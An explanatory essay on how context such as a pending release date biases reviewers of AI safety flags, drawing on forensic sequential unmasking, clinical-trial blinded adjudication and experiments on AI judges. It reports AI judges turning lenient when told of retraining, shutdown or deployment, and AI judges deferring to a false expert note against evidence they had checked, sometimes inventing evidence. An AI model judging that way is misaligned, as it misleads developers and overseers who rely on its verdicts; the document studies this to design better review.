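Stewart and Kukucka tested how confidence scores affected 149 members of the public. Each participant compared a security camera image of a robber with three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. None of the three was the robber. The researchers randomly gave the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the top score as most like the robber (4.2 on a seven-point scale) and the face with the lowest score as least like him (3.2). But the scores had no effect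 on whom they accused. The 110 who picked someone split about evenly among the three scores.

In a second task, the researchers replaced the scores with biographical details. One man had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when the robbery happened, and the third had served in the military. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the prisoner, and 23% the veteran. The details had only a marginal effect on the similarity ratings, so the two tasks gave nearly opposite results.

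Stewart and Kukucka offer several explanations. The first task used white faces and the second used Black faces, which the mostly white participants would have found harder to tell apart. A story may also be more persuasive than a number. The participants also weren't paying close attention, as only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item memory check. Their inattention may be why the man in prison got no benefit from a perfect alibi. Stewart and Kukucka think their results understate the bias, because real searches return longer lists and closer lookalikes.

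This experiment is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score would change a safety reviewer's verdict, though the score may well change how serious a flag looks. The study that shuffled fingerprint lists is better evidence, because its participants were working examiners and the order of the lists affected their decisions.

### When the hint is right

Curley and colleagues argue in their review that bias and error are different. Most suspects whose prints reach an examiner probably did leave the prints found at the scene, so a detail that pushes the examiner towards a match will often push them towards the correct verdict. On this view, an examiner who takes a confession into account is reasoning sensibly from all the available information.

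Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short clips in the style of security footage and asked whether a face matched the person in each clip. In some trials, participants were told beforehand that the face did or did not match. When the face did match, being told so made participants faster, more confident and more accurate. In another experiment, by Searston, Tangen and Eva, participants declared more matches when the crime was serious, but their overall accuracy didn't change.

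Stewart and Kukucka call this argument "dangerously misguided". A verdict that rests on a confession adds no independent evidence, and the court may then count the confession twice, as Thompson warned.

Whatever its merits in court, the argument doesn't apply to a reviewer who is thinking about a release date. A confession is evidence of guilt because guilty people confess more often than innocent people do. But the release date is the same for real failures and false alarms in the same batch, so it can't help the reviewer tell them apart.

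The argument is stronger for other kinds of information. The forensic scientists Rudin and Inman, cited by Curley and colleagues, warn that an examiner who knows nothing about a case may run the wrong tests. A safety reviewer who sees one answer without the earlier conversation could make a similar mistake. The predecessor's good record is a harder case. It makes a failure less likely, but it can't show whether this answer broke the policy.

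Curley and colleagues also suggest that shared context makes experts more consistent. They point out that the original DNA analysts, who knew about the testimony, agreed with one another, while the 17 outsiders did not. This gives developers a reason to be careful with agreement rates, since two reviewers who both know that a launch is on Friday may agree because of the date rather than the evidence.

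### Why awareness is a weak remedy

The simplest response would be to tell reviewers about these biases and ask them to be careful. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries, suggests why that might fail. The examiners regarded their judgements as nearly infallible. They were more likely to see contextual bias in other forensic disciplines than in their own, and least likely to think that it affected them. An examiner with these beliefs could agree with everything in a training course on bias and still conclude that it didn't apply to them.

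Murrie and Boccaccini found that the experts in their experiment accepted that the bias existed but had what the researchers call a "blind spot" about themselves. After the experiment, they sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with others, then asked who was most vulnerable to bias. Pacific Standard reports that public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

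People also struggle to set information aside when they know they should. The five experts in the Madrid experiment had been told to ignore the cover story. Curley, Breese and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment in which participants compared pairs of faces shown with made-up verdicts from recognition software. The researchers had asked participants to disregard the verdicts, but the verdicts still influenced their answers.

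The survey measured beliefs, so we can't conclude from it that a warning would have no effect on verdicts. But Kunda's account of motivated reasoning gives a reason to expect only a small effect. A reviewer who tries to correct for a pending launch has to guess what they would have decided without it, and they can't consider facts that never came to mind.

### Whether an AI judge escapes the problem

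A developer who gives the review to an AI model may not avoid the problem. The model has no colleagues to disappoint and no bonus that depends on the launch, but it learned from human writing and from human ratings of its answers, so it may have picked up some of human reviewers' habits.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (*Context Over Content*, 2026) tested whether an AI judge becomes lenient when told the consequences of its verdicts. They collected 1,520 answers from three sets of test questions and kept the answers unchanged throughout. Some answers were safe, some were plain refusals, some were openly harmful, and others were borderline. One borderline answer explained how bleach reacts with ammonia and said that the reaction is faster at higher concentrations, but left out the usual safety warnings.

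Three models then labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The first gave no information about consequences. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The full design called for 18,240 judgements, but the published tables for one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, cover noticeably fewer answers than planned.

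That model's verdicts changed the most. On borderline answers from the HarmBench test set, it labelled 33.1% unsafe when told nothing about the consequences and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment message to make judges stricter, because it promised a reward for high scores instead of a penalty for low ones. Of the three messages, the deployment message is also the closest to a review where a release is waiting on the result.

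The other results are much less consistent. On borderline answers from another test set, WildGuard, the deployment message slightly raised the same model's share of unsafe labels, from 34.9% to 37.2%. Gupta and colleagues made 36 comparisons on each test set between verdicts on the same group of answers with and without a message. The share of unsafe labels fell in 30 of the HarmBench comparisons but in only 16 of the WildGuard ones, where it rose in 13 and stayed the same in 7. In the paper's detailed tables, each judge's share of unsafe labels fell by only about 1 to 2 percentage points on average across both sets and all three messages, which is a smaller drop than the paper's summary gives.

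The paper's main significance test overstates the evidence for the pattern. It counts 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient, including those in which nothing changed, although the detailed tables show 46 falls and 10 ties, a total of 56. It also treats the comparisons as independent, but for each group of answers, all three messages were compared with the same set of judgements made without a message. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in that baseline, it would seem more lenient in all three comparisons.

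The experiment also lacked a control message, a paragraph of similar length with no mention of consequences. Without one, it is hard to know whether the judges responded to the stakes or just to a longer prompt. A response to prompt length would explain the odd finding that threats and rewards had much the same effect.

Gupta and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 didn't mention the consequences in its visible reasoning in any of 4,560 judgements. If so, a developer couldn't catch the bias by reading what the judge wrote. But they searched for mentions by keyword, and the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". A few of these should have appeared by chance in thousands of passages about dangerous requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search wasn't working properly.

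All three judges are open models that were well behind the best models by the time the paper appeared. Gupta and colleagues tested no proprietary models or specialised safety classifiers. The experiment is a reason for developers to run the same check on their own graders, but poor evidence of how a current grader would behave.

### An AI judge that can check the facts

A second experiment used better controls and newer models but tested a different kind of influence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that can investigate by running code, searching files or querying a database. The judges had to decide whether another AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records from one database to another. Automatic checks had already established the right answers.

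Each judge assessed every item three times without any hint, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. With this note, all four judges reversed some of their correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks, by as much as 40% in the worst case. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

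This result is worrying because the judges often had proof in front of them that the expert was wrong. Giving some weight to an expert's opinion is reasonable, and the judges had no way of knowing that the expert didn't exist, but in one example a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly and then failed the work anyway. Brown and colleagues used a panel of other models to classify the harmful reversals. In about 70% of the reversals by the two strongest judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

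Claude judges that took more steps to investigate were more likely to end up agreeing with the false note, although the correlation was weak. This resembles Kunda's finding that people who think harder about an issue can still be biased. The two open models, however, reversed their verdicts less often when they investigated more.

A note asserting that the work contained a specific error shifted the judge's verdicts much more than a note asking it to check for that error. Confident wording had more effect than hesitant wording, and notes attributed to an expert had more effect than notes attributed to another AI judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had no more effect than filler text of the same length, so prompt length can't explain the results.

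On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes claiming failure misled the judges more than false notes claiming success. On those four, the judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work, which is the reverse of motivated dismissal. On the fifth, a set of software repairs, false claims of success misled them more. None of the tasks involved judging harmful content, so a developer can't assume that either pattern would hold for safety flags.

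Warnings helped the AI judges more than the evidence on people would suggest. Adding one line telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. However, the researchers knew which trick they were defending against, so a general warning would probably help less. The line also reduced the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that the notes corrected, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues estimate that about a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation, and most of the rest from deference that happened to be right.

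Using an AI judge doesn't guarantee an independent verdict, especially if its prompt includes someone else's conclusion. One practical advantage over a human reviewer is that a developer can give it the same flag with and without the release date as many times as necessary, with no memory carried over between trials.

### An experiment on release dates

None of these experiments tested people who review AI safety flags, and none measured the effect of telling such reviewers that a release was waiting. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who thought they were working for a prosecutor and from AI judges that read a sentence about deployment. Both make it plausible that a release date would change reviewers' verdicts, but neither shows by how much.

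A developer could test whether a release deadline changes reviewers' verdicts at fairly low cost. It would need old flags that experts have already settled without a deadline, and reviewers who haven't seen them. The developer would tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers that the model ships on Friday, and the other half that it is a research model with no planned release. In the earlier example with 100 flags, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation increased the share of real failures dismissed from 23% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large, the developer would need roughly 110 verdicts on real failures from each half. It would need more in practice because verdicts from the same reviewer tend to be similar.

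The reviewers would also have to believe the story, and they may do so only once. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that he doubted forensic experts would ever believe his team again, even in a study with no deception.

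## Controlling what the reviewer sees, and when

Reviewers who know the release date can't easily set it aside, so a developer would do better not to tell them. This is simple in principle because the date has no bearing on the verdict. It is harder to handle information that reviewers need eventually but that could bias their reading of the transcript, such as the grader's reasons for raising the flag. Forensic scientists have a method for such cases called sequential unmasking, in which the examiner first studies only the evidence, records a judgement, and then sees the more suggestive material.

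### From DNA samples to a general method

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008), a letter to a forensic science journal, proposed the method for DNA analysts. A DNA profile lists which genetic variants (alleles) a person has at a set of sites. A crime-scene sample may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may interpret the unclear parts to fit it. For instance, if the suspect has an allele that is missing from the sample, the analyst can assume the test failed to detect it.

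Under the 2008 scheme, the analyst starts with the crime-scene sample and records which alleles it contains, how many people contributed to it, how likely the test was to have missed something, and which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the list of alleles that include or exclude a person. Next, the laboratory calculates how common the possible contributors are in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last, after recording how likely the test was to have missed something, so switching to a more convenient estimate would stand out.

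The analyst could still change anything afterwards, as long as they documented the change. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too lenient, because writing down a biased change doesn't make it less biased. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the order but has examiners record how confident they are in their first analysis, and limits later changes to it. They suggest several limits without choosing between them. A laboratory could cap the share of judgements that an examiner may revise, or allow additions but no deletions. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgements but either forbid changes to confident ones or send those to another examiner.

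Dror and Kukucka published an expanded form in 2021 for fields in which there may be no suspect's sample to compare, such as pathology and digital forensics. It is also meant to reduce random inconsistency, which can be large even without bias. In one study, fingerprint examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. The examiner still begins with the raw evidence, but the laboratory decides beforehand what else the examiner will see and in what order, using three criteria:

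- Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes an examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how far different people would take the information to mean the same thing.
- Relevance is how central the information is to the task.

Examiners see the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist, who should examine the body before anything else. Examiners record which information they used, when they used it and what they did to limit its influence. The expanded form sets no fixed limit on changes, but examiners should document and justify them.

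The criteria can conflict. A suspect's fingerprint is essential to a comparison but also strongly suggestive, so the examiner does see it, but late. A confession is suggestive and irrelevant, so the examiner shouldn't see it at all.

### The case manager and the worksheet

Someone has to know all the facts to decide which ones to pass on. Krane and colleagues gave this job to a case manager, who knows the context, chooses the tests, and sends the analyst only what the analysis requires.

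*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for controlling what a reviewer sees and when. The case manager enters a piece of information and its source, then rates the information from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. Higher ratings are worse on all three scales. The case manager uses the remaining columns to explain the ratings and plan how to limit any harm.

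The worksheet comes with suggested ratings based on published experiments. A colleague's verdict on the same evidence gets 4 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance. Knowing that a person's case depends on the result gets 5, 1 and 5. A release date would probably score much the same, since it is unambiguous but irrelevant to judging the transcript.

A worked example from fingerprint analysis is a close model for handling an automated grader. The ranking of a fingerprint database's search results is useful, but the experiment with shuffled lists found that it can sway the examiner. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search, shuffle the candidates and remove the scores. The examiner would see the original ranking only after a first analysis, and would have to justify any later change of mind.

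The worksheet has weaknesses. The examiner may fill it in when there is no case manager, but an examiner who rates how suggestive a confession is must first learn that there was one. Quigley-McBride and colleagues leave open how high a rating should be before a laboratory withholds the information. When the research centre CSAFE publicised it, Quigley-McBride was still inviting laboratories to take part in the worksheet's first tests.

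The paperwork could also lead people to trust a review more than they should. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures of this kind. They count this as a benefit, which it is if the procedures make experts more accurate. Executives might give a safety review the same extra weight before anyone had shown that the procedures make reviewers more accurate.

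### Ten things a reviewer might be told

The table applies these ideas to safety review. Its classification is a proposal based on the relevance test described earlier. Under that test, a fact is relevant if it would change how likely we are to see this transcript, either if the failure were real or if it were not.

| Information | Relevant to the verdict? | When the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|
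| Earlier conversation and the developer's instructions to the model | Yes | First, with names and dates removed |
| The grader's score and reasons | Partly | After a first verdict |
| A known fault in this prompt or its scoring | Yes | After the grader's reasons |
| How often this test has misfired before | Disputable | Never |
| The predecessor's answer to the same prompt | Disputable | Never |
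| A filter in the finished product that would block the answer | No | Never |
| Another reviewer's verdict | No | Never |
| The model's name | No | Never |
| The release date | No | Never |
| The running count of confirmed flags | No | Never |

The misfire rate is the hardest to classify. If 70% of a test's past flags were false alarms, a reviewer who disregards this seems to be ignoring evidence. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the results of similar past cases 3 for irrelevance, the middle of their scale, but 4 for biasing power. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) describes how experience with past cases misleads psychiatrists. A psychiatrist who works on a ward where many patients fake psychosis may come to expect faking in the next patient.

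The misfire rate is better accounted for in the policy's criteria, which the developer can adjust once it has measured the rate. If reviewers also know the rate, they may count it twice. Suppose 30% of flags are real, and a flagged transcript has features that are three times as common in real failures as in false alarms. The chance that this flag is real is 56%, but a reviewer who adjusts for the 30% a second time will put it at about 36%.

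The misfire rate may also be wrong. Unless someone has audited the old flags, "this test misfires 70% of the time" only means that earlier reviewers dismissed 70% of its flags. If they did so because a release was waiting, the next reviewer would see a rate inflated by their bias.

A specific fault is different because the reviewer can check for it in the transcript. OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests for translation, which its policies allow. A reviewer who knows this can check whether a flagged prompt asks for a translation. Being told only that the test is unreliable gives the reviewer nothing to check and an excuse to dismiss any flag.

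Seeing the previous model's answer might help a reviewer who is unsure how strictly to apply the policy. But if the previous model gave the same bad answer, the reviewer may decide that the new one is "no worse" and dismiss the flag, even though the question was whether the new answer breaks the policy. The developer can compare the models after reviewers have judged each answer separately.

A filter that blocks the answer before users see it reduces the danger, so the people deciding on release have good reason to worry less. But the model still failed the test, and the next product might not have the filter.

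Some models may have special rules. For example, a model built for doctors might be allowed to discuss lethal doses. The case manager can send the reviewer the policy that applies without naming the model.

Reviewers see the grader's opinion because their job is to check it, and the grader's reasons may point them to a sentence they missed. They don't see a colleague's verdict, because a second human verdict is useful mainly when it is independent of the first.

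### One flag in three steps

Take the transcript in which a man asks how to read his sister's messages. A developer could handle it as follows.

1. The case manager removes anything that identifies the model or the release and sends the reviewer the transcript, the policy and its scoring rubric. The reviewer records a verdict (confirm, dismiss or undecided), a confidence from 1 to 5, and the passage that decided it.
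2. The case manager sends the grader's score and reasons. The reviewer keeps or changes the verdict and logs why.
3. The case manager sends any known faults of the test that might apply, from a list written before the test was run. The reviewer again keeps or changes the verdict and logs why.

Suppose the reviewer dismisses the flag at the first step with a confidence of 2, because the model refused and gave no instructions. The reviewer then reads the grader's reasons, which quote the remark that installing a monitoring app takes a few minutes with the phone unlocked. The reviewer had read this as a warning to possible victims, but now notices that it also tells the brother what access he needs. The reviewer changes the verdict to confirm and logs that sentence as the reason.

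At the third step, the list of faults includes a note that the grader often flags refusals followed by harmless material on the same subject, as the grader in *SARSteer* did. The note describes this answer fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the material is harmless, which is the point in dispute, so the reviewer keeps the verdict.

The 2015 letter suggests a rule for changing verdicts. A reviewer could revise a verdict held with low confidence by giving a reason, which should cite something in the transcript or the policy, so "the grader was very sure" would not be enough. A change to a verdict held with confidence of 4 or 5 would go to a second reviewer who knows neither the first verdict nor the proposed change. The rule has to apply equally in both directions, because requiring a second reviewer only for changes from dismiss to confirm would favour dismissal.

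The developer should also record how many flags reviewers have confirmed after the first step and how many they have confirmed by the end. In the earlier example, the gate allowed 20 failures in 1,000 answers and the grader raised 32 flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 23 flags at the first step and 20 by the end. The model passes only because reviewers changed some of their decisions after seeing the grader's reasons and the list of faults. Those changes may all be right, and with both totals and the log, the people deciding on release can read the reasons for the changes and judge for themselves.

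The first step is weaker if the queue contains only flagged answers, because the reviewer then knows that the grader objected to every one. The developer can fix this by mixing in some answers that the grader passed, which it needs to do anyway to find the failures that the grader missed.

### Objections in the journals

The 2008 letter drew two published objections. The biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence the analysis, but pointed out that nobody knew how often it did. He added that laboratories that adopted the scheme would have no way of knowing whether it had helped.

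Krane and colleagues replied that bias of this kind is among the best-established findings in psychology, and cited studies from other forensic fields. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, then read those studies and reported that four had tested only students. The largest study of professionals, in which 180 mental health experts assessed insanity pleas, had found no significant bias. Ostrum wanted more research before any remedy was adopted, because a hasty one might create worse problems than the one it was meant to solve.

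In their second reply, Krane and colleagues showed that Ostrum had underrated at least one experiment. The "students" in a 1984 handwriting study were 12 trained examiners taking college courses part-time, and four of them already worked for police agencies and had qualified to testify in court. Six examiners received handwriting from one suspect, along with suggestive information about the case, and four of them wrongly concluded that he had signed three forged cheques. The other six received handwriting from three suspects without the suggestive information, and all of them correctly cleared all three. Because the groups differed in both respects, the extra suspects may have helped as much as the missing information.

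Another of their arguments fails. They cited the experiment in which six fingerprint experts re-examined 48 pairs of prints and one verdict switched to a match. They wrote that an error rate of about 2% was high enough to justify prevention. But that pair was shown without any background information, so hiding information could not have prevented the switch.

They argued that sequential unmasking has "virtually no cost", so laboratories should use it while the research continues: "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." For an AI developer, this is a good argument for removing the release date from a review form, which takes a few minutes. The argument is weaker for the three-step protocol, which needs a case manager, careful redaction and more of the reviewer's time for every flag.

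### Whether the order improves verdicts

Wells's complaint is still reasonable, because recent experiments give little sign that changing the order alone improves final verdicts. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people to assess an invented sex offender's risk of reoffending. Most had no experience of such work. Participants first used a standard scoring tool based on his age and criminal record. The researchers then told them that the correct result was a below-average risk, and asked whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same.

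| What participants read | Departed from the tool's score |
|---|---|
| Only the facts the tool needed | 48% |
| Irrelevant facts as well, before using the tool | 76% |
| Irrelevant facts as well, after using the tool | 72% |

The irrelevant facts included the man's lack of empathy for his victim, and almost everyone who departed from the score went higher. Withholding those facts made a large difference, but delaying them made almost none. The researchers calculated that the data were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it helped. That ratio fell to 2.75 when they left out the quarter of participants who had misused the tool, so the evidence that delay doesn't help is only moderate.

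Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride objected that the experiment was not a fair test of the expanded method, because it only delayed irrelevant facts and the method would exclude them. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, answered that forensic psychologists often can't exclude such facts, because their field has no clear rule about what is relevant and German law requires an assessment of the individual case. An AI developer is better placed to exclude them, because it has a written policy and no law obliges it to tell reviewers the launch date.

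The critics also complained that real assessors don't learn the correct score halfway through. The researchers said they had revealed it so that everyone would start from the same point. For safety review, a more important limit is that participants gave their overall assessment only once, at the end. The central step in the protocol for flags is to record a verdict before reading the irrelevant facts, and no participant did this.

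*Blind to the Truth?*, an experiment with 467 participants, had a similar result. Participants scored an alleged victim's statement on four specific criteria and then judged whether it was credible overall. Background information about the case had no effect on the four scores but strongly biased the overall judgement, and delaying the information did not reduce this bias. This suggests that reviewers should base their verdict on answers to narrow questions, such as whether the model described a method and whether the user could act on it, instead of on a general impression.

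Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) did have professionals record a verdict at each stage, in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*. They emailed 1,111 people through a US organisation of medical examiners, and 252 responded. Each respondent reviewed four cases in which a person had died from a single gunshot. In one stage they saw autopsy photographs, which were the same for everyone. In the other they saw a story and scene pictures that suggested either suicide or homicide. The researchers varied which stage came first.

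The stories influenced people's verdicts more than the autopsies did, and recording a verdict before reading the story did little to stop people from changing it. In one case, 20 of the 33 people who saw the autopsy first called the death a homicide and none called it a suicide. After they read the suicide story, 19 of the 31 who still answered chose suicide and two chose homicide.

Final verdicts agreed with the story more often when the physical evidence came first, which is not what supporters of sequential unmasking would hope for. Across all four cases, the published counts imply that verdicts agreed with the story 74% of the time when it came last and 52% when it came first.

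Many of these changes may have been sensible. Whether police saw the victim raise a gun is relevant to how she died, and the autopsy photographs alone might not have settled it. The experiment can't show whether the later verdicts were less accurate, because the researchers had altered the stories and pictures, which left no correct answer to score against, and nearly half of the answers were missing. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a first verdict to keep later information from influencing the final one.

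The evidence is stronger for hiding the release date than for delaying the grader's score, because participants who never saw the irrelevant facts were less biased. Showing the score late may not reduce its effect on the final verdict, but the developer still gets a first verdict that the score could not influence. The developer can use the first verdicts for the official count, or compare the totals from the first and final verdicts with known answers to find out which is more accurate. None of these experiments involved safety reviewers, so a developer would have to make that comparison itself.

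### How hidden facts get out

All of this assumes the facts stay hidden. Krane and colleagues worried that case managers would accidentally reveal information to analysts. They suggested an information firewall between the two, which they expected might require laboratories to reorganise. At an AI company, even a message asking for the verdicts by Thursday could reveal something the reviewer shouldn't know. A fixed turnaround time for every batch would remove the need for such messages.

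A case manager could also influence the result without leaking anything, by choosing which known faults to send. Someone who wants the model to pass might search for faults only after seeing how many flags there are. The proposed protocol therefore needs the list of known faults to exist before the test starts, and the log should show who added each fault and when.

The answers may reveal which model wrote them. A reviewer who has read several hundred of the predecessor's answers may recognise their usual length, their layout or the way the model refuses. Rewriting the answers to disguise them would be a mistake, because the verdict may depend on exact wording, as it does with the sister's phone. Instead, the developer can test whether reviewers recognise the model by giving them a batch with equal numbers of answers from two models and asking them, after they have given their verdicts, to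 guess which model wrote each answer. In 100 guesses, random guessing would nearly always get between 40 and 60 right, so a score of 75 would mean that the model's identity was not really hidden.

Staff may know the launch calendar anyway, from meetings or colleagues. That knowledge does less harm if reviewers can't tell which flags belong to the model about to launch, which requires a queue that mixes flags from several models. Reviewers from another team or an outside firm would know less about the calendar, though an outside firm that wants its contract renewed may have its own reason to dismiss flags. Redaction won't hide a launch in a company of thirty people, so the honest course there is to record that the reviewers knew about it.

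The running count is hard to hide from a reviewer who handles all 32 flags, because they can keep a tally. If they also know that the gate allows 20 failures, they will know that the twenty-first confirmation exceeds the limit. Dividing the flags among several reviewers, and not telling them the limit, would leave each with only a rough idea of the total.

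## What clinical trials show about blinded review of outcomes

Hiding the release date and the model's name protects the verdict on a single transcript from bias. But a regression is a difference between two models' totals, and reviewers can distort that difference by requiring slightly more evidence to confirm the candidate model's flags than its predecessor's. This bias can be too small to notice in any one verdict.

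Clinical trials have the same structure as reviews of AI safety tests. Researchers give one group of patients a new treatment and another group the usual care or a dummy pill, then count how many in each group had, say, a stroke or a wound that failed to heal. Somebody has to decide which cases count, and that person may hope the new treatment works. Trial researchers call an assessor blinded if the assessor doesn't know which treatment the patient received, and they have measured what happens when assessors do know.

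### From a suspected bleed to a final verdict

In large trials, a committee of specialists often makes the final decision about each reported event. *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* (Cook, Deane et al., 2024) describes how this endpoint adjudication works in REVISE, a trial of whether the acid-reducing drug pantoprazole prevents bleeding in intensive-care patients on ventilators. The committee decides whether each suspected upper-gut bleed was "clinically important".

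1. The trial's leaders write down what counts. A bleed has to be visible (the patient vomits blood, for example) and has to come with at least one of five signs that have no other cause. These are a drop in blood pressure of 20 mmHg or more, a new drug to raise blood pressure, a drop in haemoglobin of 2 g/dl or more within a day, a transfusion of at least two units of blood, and a procedure to stop the bleeding.
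2. Hospital staff report every suspected bleed and send in the doctors' and nurses' notes, test results and treatment records, with the patient's identity removed. The trial's central office checks the file and leaves out the forms that show which treatment the patient received.
3. Two doctors read the file independently. One of them reads every case in the trial, and a random draw picks the other from the committee. Neither knows the drug, the hospital or the other's verdict.
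4. If the two disagree, they discuss the case by video. If they still disagree, a third doctor reads the file without knowing what they decided, and that verdict stands.
5. The committee's verdicts become the trial's official count. ICH, the international body that sets common standards for drug trials, asks in its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* that any later correction to trial data be traceable and leave the original entry visible.

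Before the committee started work, ten members practised by judging ten suspected bleeds and comparing their reasoning. They then judged ten more and agreed on 80% of the main verdicts. When they went back to the first ten, they agreed on all of them, though this probably overstates their consistency because they had seen those cases before. The practice also exposed gaps in the definition. The committee decided to count visible bleeding with none of the five signs as a minor bleed, and not to consider whether an acid-reducing drug could have prevented the bleeding, because that had no bearing on how serious the bleed was.

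Safety reviewers could practise in the same way on twenty old flags before they review a candidate model. The developer could then fix any gaps in the policy, such as the one about monitoring apps, while no release depends on the decision.

Extra assessors help only if they make different mistakes. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the example of assessors who each mistake 10% of non-events for events. The majority verdict of three assessors is wrong for only 2.8% of non-events if their errors are independent, but for 10%, the same as for a single assessor, if they always make the same mistakes. Kahan and colleagues found little benefit in using more than three. Three safety reviewers who all know a launch is on Friday have a reason to make the same mistakes, so a developer can't count on a majority vote to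 remove their bias.

ICH advises that committees reviewing trial outcomes typically not know which treatment each patient received, even in open-label trials, where patients and their doctors do know. It also recommends that committees have written procedures, document their decisions and manage their members' conflicts of interest.

### What assessors miss when they know the treatment

The best evidence on bias in unblinded assessors comes from trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with usable data, covering 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes were matters of judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe angina was.

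Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the blinded and unblinded assessors' verdicts using odds ratios. The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who didn't. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, so a figure below 1 means the treated group did better. They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' to get a ratio of odds ratios. If this is below 1, the unblinded assessors made the new treatment look better than the blinded ones did.

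For example, suppose that each group has 100 patients, and that blinded assessors find 30 unhealed wounds in the control group and 25 in the treated group. The odds ratio is (25 ÷ 75) ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or 0.78. Unblinded assessors agree about the control group but find only 19 unhealed wounds in the treated group. That difference of six verdicts out of 200 lowers the odds ratio to 0.55, making a modest benefit look large. The ratio of the unblinded odds ratio to the blinded one is 0.70.

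Across the 21 trials, the pooled ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), meaning that unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. An updated analysis, with searches up to 2024, found 66 trials. The 43 with enough data, covering 7,055 patients, gave the best current estimate, a pooled ratio of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), or an exaggeration of 29%. The ratio was 0.57 in trials with industry funding, which may be relevant to AI companies that review their own models, though subgroup results are less reliable than the overall figure.

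The 2012 analysis also shows which failures the unblinded assessors missed.

| Group | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Control | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

The unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures than blinded assessors did in both groups, but the shortfall was about twice as large among patients who had received the new treatment. They favored the new treatment by being more lenient toward it, not by being harsh on the control group. If safety reviewers behave similarly, they may dismiss too many flags for both the new model and its predecessor, and a developer that checked only for harshness toward the predecessor would miss the bias.

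Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial. Most of their disagreements cancelled out, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In one multiple sclerosis trial, changing it for two of 140 patients would have been enough. A developer therefore learns little about whether its reviewers are biased from finding that they agree with an outside expert on nine flags in ten, and needs to know whether the disagreements mostly favour one model.

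Ratios varied widely between trials, from 0.02 to 14.4, and in six of the 21 the unblinded assessors did not make the treatment look better. One of the six compared a pill with an intravenous form of the same drug for an eye infection, and its unblinded assessors strongly favoured the older, intravenous form. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average to correct the result of a single trial. Similarly, a developer can't correct for bias in a review by adding 29% to the candidate model's failures.

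Assessors who give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts show a similar bias. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 16 trials and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. Replacing "confirm" and "dismiss" with a severity score from 1 to 10 would therefore probably not remove the bias.

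### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

In many of these trials, the two assessors differed in more than whether they knew which treatment the patient had received. An unblinded surgeon might examine a wound directly while a blinded colleague looked at a photograph of it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues checked for five such differences and found at least one in each of the 21 trials. The result did not clearly depend on any of the five, but 21 trials are too few to rule out their influence.

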